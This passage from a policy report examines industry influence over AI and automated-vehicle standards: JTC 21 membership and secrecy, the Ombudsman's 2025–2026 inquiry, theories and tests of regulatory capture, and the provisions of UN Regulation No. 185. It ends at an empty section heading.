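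Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three national bodies that publish the membership of their AI committees. At France's AFNOR, more than half the members came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society, and Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM each had several participants. The British body, BSI, which remains part of the European system after Brexit, listed 89 members. More than half came from industry, about one in five were academics, and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and more branches of Philips were represented than civil society organisations. These lists are better evidence than the LinkedIn search because the standards bodies published them and because they cover the level at which countries decide how to vote. But three countries cannot represent the whole membership, and bodies that publish lists may differ from those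 that do not.

Some company employees also lead national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must keep to the national position, but one JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts others to object, or support a proposal without much conviction.

Companies have also hosted and sponsored the meetings. In February 2024 the Irish standards body held a JTC 21 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the host country chooses the venue and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Hosting is weak evidence of influence over a text, but it does suggest who pays for the meetings, since a national body without the budget for a plenary will welcome a company's offer.

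Large firms gain a further advantage from working on both the European and the international committees. JTC 21 takes some of its texts from SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 when Corporate Europe Observatory wrote, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working groups. JTC 21's own work programme listed more than a third of the standards in development as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the European consumer, labour, environmental and small-business bodies, which would need roughly twice the resources to follow both committees, according to Dornier. None of the newsletter's contributors could attend SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney in person, so they had to report on it from the documents.

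### The price of a seat

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Someone from a non-profit also has to learn the procedures, and one such expert needed nine months to get access to the documents. According to Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, consolidating the feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. A company can treat this work as a business expense because a favourable standard reduces its compliance costs, but a non-profit gets no such return.

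The EU funds four organisations to partly close the gap between those who can afford to take part and those who can't. They may take part in standards work but can't vote. Annex III of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation sets the criteria they must meet. The Commission told the Ombudsman how much it gives them in an average year.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
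|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes a working group |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

The four grants add up to about €4.2 million and cover all European standardisation, from machinery and toys to AI. ETUC's share would probably pay for four or five people in Brussels, before any travel. Funding grew between 2015 and 2023, and the bodies' participation in technical groups has increased along with it. A Commission evaluation in June 2025 found that EU funding offsets most of their costs, but that the length and expense of the process and a shortage of people with standardisation skills still held them back. The Commission has made other grants to recruit experts from universities, small firms and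 societal organisations, and the StandICT.eu scheme funds individual experts. Several other groups also take part, including the children's rights charity 5Rights and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

Funding for participation goes mainly to the European level, although voting is national. In a survey of member states in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 respondents had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standardisation, and four had one for all these groups. The EU-funded bodies think patchy national participation limits their influence in Europe.

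In October 2026 the Commission proposed new standardisation rules that would widen participation for smaller firms and cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A shorter process would be cheaper to follow to the end, but it may not help small participants if it requires more meetings per month, which a company with a standards department could attend more easily than a charity with one expert.

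### Who comments at WP.29

The balance at the UN forum is different because governments do much of the work themselves. Comments submitted on the AI group's draft in May and June 2026 give a rough measure of active participation. The nine parties that submitted or co-signed comments were five governments, three industry associations and CITA, whose members do some of the testing work that European regulators call a technical service. No consumer, road-safety or other public-interest organisation commented.

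Governments outweighed industry by five to three in that round, whereas public authorities at JTC 21 are only one part of a disputed half. But JTC 21 has more participants from outside both government and industry. At WP.29, government officials are almost the only people representing the public interest, and they may also want to help their own carmakers. One round of comments on a non-binding document is a small sample, and written comments do not show who sat silently in the meeting.

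Carmakers have no votes at WP.29, so they cannot gain more by opening branches. They can still be heard more than once, because the industry has three associations in the AI group. Each association has to agree on a single position first, so a company with an extreme view may lose the argument inside its own association, whereas at JTC 21 it could send its own staff.

### What outsiders can read

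Outsiders can trace much of the UN groups' drafting through published papers, but they cannot tell from an OICA paper which carmaker wanted a particular sentence.

JTC 21 allows much less disclosure. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. The chair starts each meeting by presenting a code of conduct, under which participants should not reveal others' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. One expert from a non-profit felt unable to say who was on the committee. Members follow the rule unevenly, and the LinkedIn count was possible only because so many of them advertise their role.

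The committee has made some efforts at openness that are unusual for a standards body. Its chair published an overview of several dozen work items in autumn 2024. The inclusiveness task group issues a newsletter that reports what stage each standard has reached and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), the task group was also to propose indicators that working groups could use to measure their own inclusiveness.

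The Commission applies stricter rules to its own expert groups, which advise it on legislation and policy. During an earlier inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that a public register should hold all relevant documents of active groups, including agendas and minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted similar rules for standards committees, covering members' affiliations, consultants' clients, working documents and balanced membership.

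The Commission rejected the idea. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and it argued that this rule would exclude the AI providers whose knowledge JTC 21 needs. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but JTC 21 could publish affiliations without excluding any company employee. The Commission also cited personal data and copyright, and said that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would first have to be assessed. Copyright could justify withholding drafts that the standards bodies later sell. Data protection is a weaker reason for withholding a list of employers, because the French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

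### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no document showing affiliations. Yet five officials from that department's AI regulation unit have access to the committee's online folders, and the Commission had explained in January that minutes go onto the same platform after each meeting. The Commission seems to think it can read the minutes there without holding them. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the refusal. It had already complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July.

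The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, to the Commission's president. She pointed out that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. She found this position hard to reconcile with recent case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

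In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers and that about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards a year earlier. It did not accept a duty to publish the committee's papers, arguing that the EU court's 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, which gave the public a right to read harmonised standards, applied only to standards already cited in the Official Journal. The Commission also said that drafts and minutes had no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

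Anjinho was satisfied with the monitoring but not with the secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, she noted that the court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and participant lists. The Commission took this as a reason to refuse, but she considered the question open. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

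The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The title of her office's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasized that request.

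The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, so her decision covers only the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced. Her suggestions are not binding on the Commission. If the Commission wants to act on them, the simplest tool is probably its own standardisation request, which already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. The Commission could publish those reports and ask for the next one to include the questionnaire's results.

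## How can capture be told apart from expertise in a finished text?

To find out whether companies steered a safety rule towards their own interests, someone has to compare the final wording with what the companies asked for and with what the public needed. Membership counts like those for JTC 21 show only who had the chance to shape the text. A committee can write a sound rule or a bad one whether its membership is balanced or made up mostly of company engineers.

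### Why regulated firms often get their way

The classic account of capture is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, a Chicago economist, started from the fact that the state has a power to coerce that companies lack. An industry that can use that power can obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He expected most industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

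Voters tolerate favours to industry because each of them loses little. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, but refiners had far more reason to study the quotas than any single motorist did. A politician who refuses such favours turns those industries into organised opponents and gains few grateful voters.

Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks that served one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that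 served two or more, and so competed with the railway, to 7,000 pounds.

Stigler concluded from such cases that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. That seems fair, because a public-spirited legislature would also choose looser truck weight limits on good roads, and more than half of his estimates for the licensing of 11 occupations were not statistically significant.

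His reasoning about stakes applies to technical working groups at least as well as to legislatures. A change in a test procedure can save a manufacturer millions and cost each buyer almost nothing, and few people outside the industry would understand the change.

Companies also compete with one another over rules, often across borders. *The New Global Rulers*, by Büthe and Mattli, studies private bodies such as ISO and IEC, whose standards usually have no rival and so become the global rule. Their 2011 summary in The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, reports a survey of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. Conflicts were common, especially between American and European firms, and governments played little part in them. The outcome depended on how well a country's own institutions fitted the international body.

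ISO and IEC admit one member body per country. In most of Europe, firms settle their differences early in a single national standards body, so they arrive with one position and hear of new proposals in time to influence them. American firms have many competing standards organisations and tend to arrive later and divided. This explains which companies win, but it is little evidence of whether the public loses, since a national body can organise its firms well and still leave consumers out.

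Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes a different way for companies to gain control of rulemaking. American agencies must consider everything submitted on a proposed rule, however much there is. A company can send letters, data, memos and petitions for years, and a court may overturn the rule if the agency mishandles a point. Staff therefore spend their time on the company's issues. Consumer and environmental groups can't afford to read the growing file, so they drop out, and the agency loses the people who could have told it which submissions to ignore.

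What Wagner calls information capture can happen even to officials who are determined to resist industry pressure, and even when the dominant companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

### What a claim of capture has to show

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets the fullest standard for proving capture. It requires an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift.

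Carpenter and Moss set a high bar for showing capture because Stigler had recommended deducing a policy's purpose from its effects. Every regulation leaves some firms better off than others, so the fact that some firms benefit is not enough to show capture. Their example is American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. The rule's stability could equally have come from public support for it, or from the difficulty of changing any American regulation.

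Older writers feared that capture would produce rules that keep competitors out, but the more plausible cases since the 1980s have involved the weakening of rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A captured safety requirement may therefore be too lax, or so expensive that only the largest firms can meet it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing it entirely, from weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm but less good than it should.

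Their standard requires proof of intent, which they accept will miss some real cases. Wagner's unintended overload would not count as capture, though the public loses just as much. The standard also doesn't settle how much bias counts as capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether one slightly weakened rule or one skipped inspection would be enough, and finds no accepted unit of measure.

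A finished text can show a shift in the industry's favour and, read with the drafting papers, some of the industry's actions. It almost never shows intent, which usually has to be established from internal memos, emails or testimony. A reader who has only the published record can therefore rarely say more than that a rule looks tilted towards its drafters.

### The rival explanation

Companies may dominate technical groups simply because they have the knowledge that led governments to delegate to them. Officials who write rules alone can write bad ones. One official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said he consulted manufacturers early to avoid rules that were "ridiculous because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, in which respondents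 valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, in a discussion of AI, that the companies supplying the expertise "are not disinterested". A company's submission usually reflects both its expertise and its interests, so a high success rate for companies could result from either expertise or capture.

Companies should win on different points depending on whether expertise or capture explains their success. If expertise explains it, they should do best on the matters they understand best, such as whether two laboratories running the same test will get the same result, and some of their changes should make the rule stricter. If capture explains it, their wins should cluster on the requirements that cost them most, whoever knows more about the subject.

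### Four tests of a finished text

To establish a clause's **provenance**, or whose submission it came from, researchers match the final wording against the papers each participant submitted. Political scientists already use software that detects reused text to trace state laws back to model bills written by lobby groups, and *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes giving this task to AI agents. Outsiders can do such matching for the UN vehicle groups but not for JTC 21.

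However, a company can propose an excellent clause, and the most effective influence may come before there is a draft to compare. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters quote a company official who spent about nine months leading the preparation of a 300-page regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really started. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". Comparing the EPA's proposal with its final rule would not have revealed that influence.

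**An outside benchmark** compares the requirement with an independent measure of harm, such as accident records, medical evidence or a measurement made in real use. This test comes closest to the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for, and it can be used even when nobody kept the drafting papers. But a new technology may have no accident record, or the only data may belong to the companies. A benchmark also covers one kind of harm and usually ignores cost, so a rule can fall short of it for good reasons.

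**Direction** means whether departures from the benchmark favour the drafters. Honest errors should fall on both sides. If each of five departures were equally likely to go either way, all five would favour the drafters by chance only once in 32 times. This overstates the evidence of capture, because a health benchmark that ignores cost will often be stricter than any factory can meet, and every compromise with feasibility will then favour industry. The analyst also has to work out what the drafters wanted. A limit stricter than the benchmark appears to favour the public, but it may suit a large company whose smaller rivals cannot meet it.

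Readers can check for **omission** by looking at what the group left out, narrowed or delayed. Yackee's *Ex Parte* (2014) distinguishes agenda building, in which groups get their ideas into a rule before it is proposed, from agenda blocking, in which they keep a subject out and so leave no clause to trace.

Every text leaves things out, so the analyst needs something to compare it with, such as the group's mandate, an earlier draft or another country's rule. Even then, a gap may have an innocent explanation. The UN AI group's cuts of June 2026, for example, could have come from lobbying, lack of time or doubts about the mandate.

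### Two invented rules

In this invented example, a working group is writing a rule on carbon monoxide from room heaters, which poisons 100 people a year. A public health institute with no ties to the industry recommends a limit of 30 parts per million in a closed test room and estimates that this would cut poisonings to 15 a year. The group's first draft adopts that limit. Manufacturers propose 50 amendments. The table shows two possible outcomes.

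| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' amendments accepted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Final limit (parts per million) | 30 | 60 |
| Expected poisonings a year | 15 | 70 |

Under Rule A, the manufacturers get four-fifths of their amendments adopted. These correct definitions, set the size of the test room and specify how to calibrate the sensors. Two of the amendments make the test harder to pass. The institute's limit stays the same, and the rule prevents 85 poisonings a year.

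Under Rule B the group rejects 40 amendments on labels, paperwork and inspection dates, and accepts ten. One of the ten, which the manufacturers wanted, doubles the limit, and it is the only amendment that affects anyone's health. With the higher limit, the rule prevents 30 poisonings instead of 85.

Judged by the number of accepted amendments, Rule A would look captured and Rule B would not. Comparing each rule with the outside benchmark classifies both correctly. The change in Rule B also favours the drafters, and the papers show that they proposed it. That would be good reason for suspicion, though the manufacturers might still produce evidence that no heater on sale can meet a limit of 30. If someone proved intent, Rule B would also be an example of weak capture, because 70 poisonings are better than 100.

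Suppose the group writing Rule A had quietly applied it only to fixed heaters, while portable ones caused 60 of the 100 poisonings. An 85 per cent reduction in the remaining 40 cases would prevent only 34 poisonings, hardly more than Rule B does. The limit would still match the benchmark exactly, and only the omission test would reveal the problem.

### Studies of comments on American rules

Most of the statistical work concerns the United States, where agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish the final version. Researchers can therefore compare the two versions and see who asked for what. They have mostly applied the provenance and direction tests, because they would have to find a separate benchmark for every rule.

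*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little evidence of such a bias. The study shows that businesses influenced the rules, but they may have done so by giving officials better data, and the study did not measure whether the changes harmed the public.

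Wagner and colleagues followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution through their history, including the years before a proposal appeared. In that early period, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. (The article gives a ratio of at least 170 to one, but these averages give about 120 to one.) Industry then supplied 81 per cent of the formal comments, and public interest groups took no part in more than half of the rules.

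When the EPA changed a proposal in response to significant comments, 83 per cent of the changes weakened it. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. About 70 per cent of the rules were revised at least once after publication, and some 13 per cent of those revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption".

The evidence from Wagner and colleagues is still weaker than it looks. They could not tell large changes from small ones, so their count has the same flaw as the count of amendments in the heater example. They assumed that every weakening change came from industry, because the EPA seldom named the commenter. The students who coded the changes sometimes disagreed, and one reliability score was as low as 0.36, against a usual minimum of about 0.75. An agency that expects to bargain may also open with a stricter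 proposal than it needs. The figures on contacts before the proposal are more reliable, since they come from the agency's own log, and they show how little an outsider can learn by starting from the published draft.

Industry also does well at a later stage, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews draft rules. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. They found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such effect when only public interest groups did.

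Other research suggests that agencies concede less than their replies imply. Tran and colleagues report that Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly from well-funded groups, probably to protect themselves in court. A provenance test based on which commenters an agency mentions would therefore exaggerate industry's success.

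### Studies of capture in AI policy

Evidence on who influences AI policy is newer and mostly concerns what companies say, with little yet on what they win. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, and nine named information management, which is closest to Wagner's theory. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Their answers are a good guide to where to look, but they are opinions, and most could not be checked against a text.

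Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, using a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from individual companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. If companies were burying regulators in technical material, their comments should have been full of references. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

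That conclusion is reasonable for the comment files but does not extend far beyond them. Tran and colleagues counted trade associations separately, and these cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. Firms may leave the heavy documentation to their associations, as carmakers do at the UN. Citations also measure only one kind of information, since a company can overwhelm an agency with its own test data without citing anything. The study did not compare the comments with the resulting policies, many of which were nonbinding guidance documents or reports.

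Tracing text from comment to rule used to require large teams of student coders, but language models can now do it with little human labor. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback, used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that was changed or added between the proposed and final rule.

| Relation of final rule to comment | Share of pairs |
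|---|---|
| Adopts the comment's specific wording | 13.8% |
| Meets the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Covers the same topic, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Rejects the suggestion | 35.4% |

A search for copied wording would have found less than half of the apparent influence. Even among provisions that changed, about 70 per cent of the pairs showed no sign that the comment had succeeded. The sample included only provisions that changed, so it cannot show how often commenters prevented a change. The four categories also do not account for how important each provision was.

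*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), which breaks EPA rules down into individual obligations, shows two further ways to miscount. Of the comments that addressed an obligation, 34.3 per cent belonged to groups of nearly identical letters, the largest a campaign of 608. Treating each letter as independent would count the same campaign many times. At the UN, a researcher would likewise have to decide whether three carmakers' associations making the same request count as three voices or one. Automatic pairing of documents also failed in four cases, once by matching a 2013 proposal with a 2024 final rule.

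## How demanding is the driverless-vehicle regulation these groups wrote?

UN Regulation No. 185, which WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026 together with Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is the closest precedent for a binding safety rule on products that AI controls. Manufacturers must do a great deal of analysis, testing and reporting, but the regulation sets almost no numerical limits on how their vehicles drive. Whether a vehicle is safe enough is mostly a matter of judgement, first by the manufacturer and then, in countries with type approval, by a public authority that checks the manufacturer's reasoning.

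### From two expert groups to one

Canada's representative traced WP.29's decade of work on automated driving to a group on intelligent transport systems and to early work on steering commanded by the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The working party GRVA dates from June 2018, and its main task was to develop requirements and assessment methods for automated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

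Two informal working groups split that task. FRAV worked on requirements for what an automated vehicle must be able to do, and VMAD worked on validation, or how to check that the vehicle can do it. They combined their results in guidelines that WP.29 adopted in June 2024. A single informal working group then turned the guidelines into legal text, also drawing on a 2022 framework document, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*.

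Governments chaired the new group, with Canada, Japan and the United States among its six co-chairs. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Progress report of the Automated Driving Systems informal group* (2025), the group's four secretaries came from the carmakers' associations AAPC and OICA, from SAE International and from JASIC, a Japanese centre where government and industry prepare positions on vehicle rules.

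GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists 278 documents on the subject for 2025. Sixteen of the papers for the group's December session in Tokyo have named authors. Governments and the European Commission's research centre wrote seven of them, OICA and its supplier counterpart CLEPA wrote five, and SAE wrote four. No consumer or road-safety body wrote any of the sixteen. Most of the industry papers are titled as proposals to "clarify" a provision, which could mean anything from rewording a sentence to narrowing a duty.

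Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the six months for objections began only on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) notified the parties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the June vote that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which cannot be right for this regulation. No manufacturer has yet obtained an approval under it, and there is no record of how strictly authorities apply it.

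### What a manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer first defines the system's operational design domain, meaning the area, road types, speeds, weather and light conditions in which it may drive. A robotaxi company might limit the domain to one city's streets, at up to 50 km/h and without snow, which would leave it with less to prove than a broader domain would.

The company must also run a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road, with regular internal and external audits, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley. Aviation regulators have long required something similar of airlines. Outside inspectors can examine whether a company has a reliable way to find hazards, decide who must fix them and check that the fix worked, even though they cannot review every engineering decision.

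Testing takes place in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. Because most of the driving will be simulated, the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible and explain where its results stop being reliable. The draft even called for information on the qualifications of the people who run the simulations.

The results go into the safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the robotaxi company might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night. Its argument would be that the sensors detect a person in dark clothing beyond the car's stopping distance. The evidence would be track measurements, simulated crossings and road data. A reader can challenge any of the three, for instance by pointing out that all the track tests used adults. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed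 167 people in 1988.

Under type approval, the authority then audits the management system, assesses the test methods and the safety case, and may run its own tests. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical events, follow up with short-term reports, and send periodic reports on broader trends. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety-related data.

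### A safety threshold without a number

The draft required a system to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Whether a system meets the second requirement depends on which human drivers the manufacturer compares it with. If, to use invented figures, all drivers average four crashes per million miles and sober, attentive drivers average two, a system with three would pass the first comparison and fail the second.

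The guidance leaves that choice to the manufacturer. In July 2026 the drafters settled on text under which the company explains how it determines and applies the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The company may compare its system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or do both, and neither approach is presumed better. Data on human drivers must be properly selected and interpreted, so an authority could reject an unduly favourable comparison group, but it would have to argue its case because the regulation gives no figure to cite.

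Consumer advocates and carmakers both criticised this threshold when NHTSA asked for comments on the draft. Consumer Reports (2026), the American testing organisation, called the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it, and wants those criteria added. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main American car industry lobby, also complained that nobody had defined the baseline. It would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers have developed measurable criteria, which would leave American manufacturers with an even vaguer duty in the meantime.

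The safety of driverless vehicles can be measured against that of human drivers once enough of the vehicles are on the road, but a manufacturer seeking its first approval has no such fleet. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) reports research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

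The regulation contains a few numbers, but they do not define safe driving as a whole. For example, a table in the global technical regulation's annex on scenarios and driving skills includes a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared for a vehicle falling back to a safe state (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on how much testing of handovers to a human is "sufficient", but its revised version dropped the references to the number of test users and to statistical methods for choosing that number.

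### The numbers in UN Regulation No. 157

WP.29's earlier rule on automated driving was much more exact. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and WP.29 later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

At 60 km/h the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front, a gap of 1.6 seconds. A formula determines when it must avoid a car that cuts in. If the two are closing at *v* metres per second, the system has to prevent a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

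*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term accounts for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes act. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 24 km/h, they are closing at 10 metres per second. The system must then avoid a crash if the cars are more than about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres, apart. An engineer can stage this on a track, and two approval authorities should get the same result.

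Regulation No. 157 already used the phrase "competent and careful human driver" as the standard for situations that its formulas do not cover. Its guidance includes a model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. WP.29 therefore had a numerical version of its threshold when it wrote the new regulation, but the model describes cars on a motorway and is of little use for deciding how cautiously to pass a parked school bus.

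Regulation No. 157 also required manufacturers to document their safety reasoning, so the two regulations differ more in how much they rely on that documentation than in their basic approach. The EU's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles falls between them, keeping performance requirements and tests but also requiring documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

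### Three disputed provisions

The drafting papers show who wanted what on some provisions, so the tests of provenance, outside benchmark, direction and omission can be applied to them. The clearest case is the clause on collisions, which in draft provided that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance objected that no driving system can guarantee this, because sensors can be blocked, other road users are unpredictable and vehicles need distance to stop. It asked NHTSA to base any American version of the clause on unreasonable risk instead.

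SAE had submitted a paper on the same clause in December 2025 and made another proposal in May. Under the May proposal, a manufacturer whose vehicle is in a collision during approval testing would have to analyse the cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. Monitoring rules and national law would cover collisions after approval. GlobalAutoRegs's list of changes in the final text does not include this clause, so the flat prohibition seems to remain.

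That result counts against capture, since the binding words stayed stricter than the American industry wanted. SAE, which was also one of the group's secretaries, proposed an explanation that would soften them in practice, because a collision in testing would lead to an investigation instead of automatic failure. But the proposal is reasonable, since automatic failure would punish a company before the cause was clear, even if someone else had hit its car.

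The safety side did less well in the dispute over inattentive users. Some systems hand control back to a person in the car, who must first be "suitably engaged", for instance by looking at the road. Under the draft, looking at "a" driving-relevant area was enough. In April 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, joined the Netherlands, the UK and Canada in asking for "a" to be changed to "the", and the group accepted the change.

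They gained little by it. The guidance they proposed alongside the new wording divides the area into zones, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display, and allows that a look at a single zone may be enough in some situations. By September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC were back with a series of further proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs:

- The person must be physically able to reach the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover.
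- Warnings must use at least two senses and become stronger if the person does not react.
- The system must keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover is complete, and fall back to a safe state if time runs out.
- Any entertainment that the vehicle permits only during automated driving must stop when the handover begins.

These proposals list what their sponsors thought the June text had omitted or left unclear. The omissions save manufacturers the cost of better warnings and monitoring, so the direction test points towards industry. The provenance of the omissions is unknown, because GlobalAutoRegs does not report that anyone opposed the stricter wording before June. The group was also working to a fixed deadline. The Alliance had asked for more precision about when a user counts as "awake" and "correctly seated", so some of the vagueness was not what its members wanted.

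The bracketed text that remained in spring 2026 mostly concerned data recording. The UK had commented on the recorder provisions in June 2025, OICA and CLEPA had proposed changes that November, and the Alliance had raised concerns about privacy and access to the data in February 2026. In May 2026 the drafters removed the last brackets and added the word "Mandatory" to a table of recording requirements. This does not look like a victory for industry, although the summaries do not describe what OICA and CLEPA had asked for.

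GRVA's experts also restored one industry amendment that month, OICA's proposal on how long and in what form manufacturers keep the data that validate their simulations. The drafting group had already agreed to the proposal but left it out, so restoring it was probably a correction rather than a late concession.

None of these cases can be measured against an outside benchmark yet. The obvious benchmark would be crashes per mile. Consumer Reports pointed out that crash counts cannot show whether a system is safe without the miles driven, and asked NHTSA to collect both.

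### Who checks the manufacturer's evidence?

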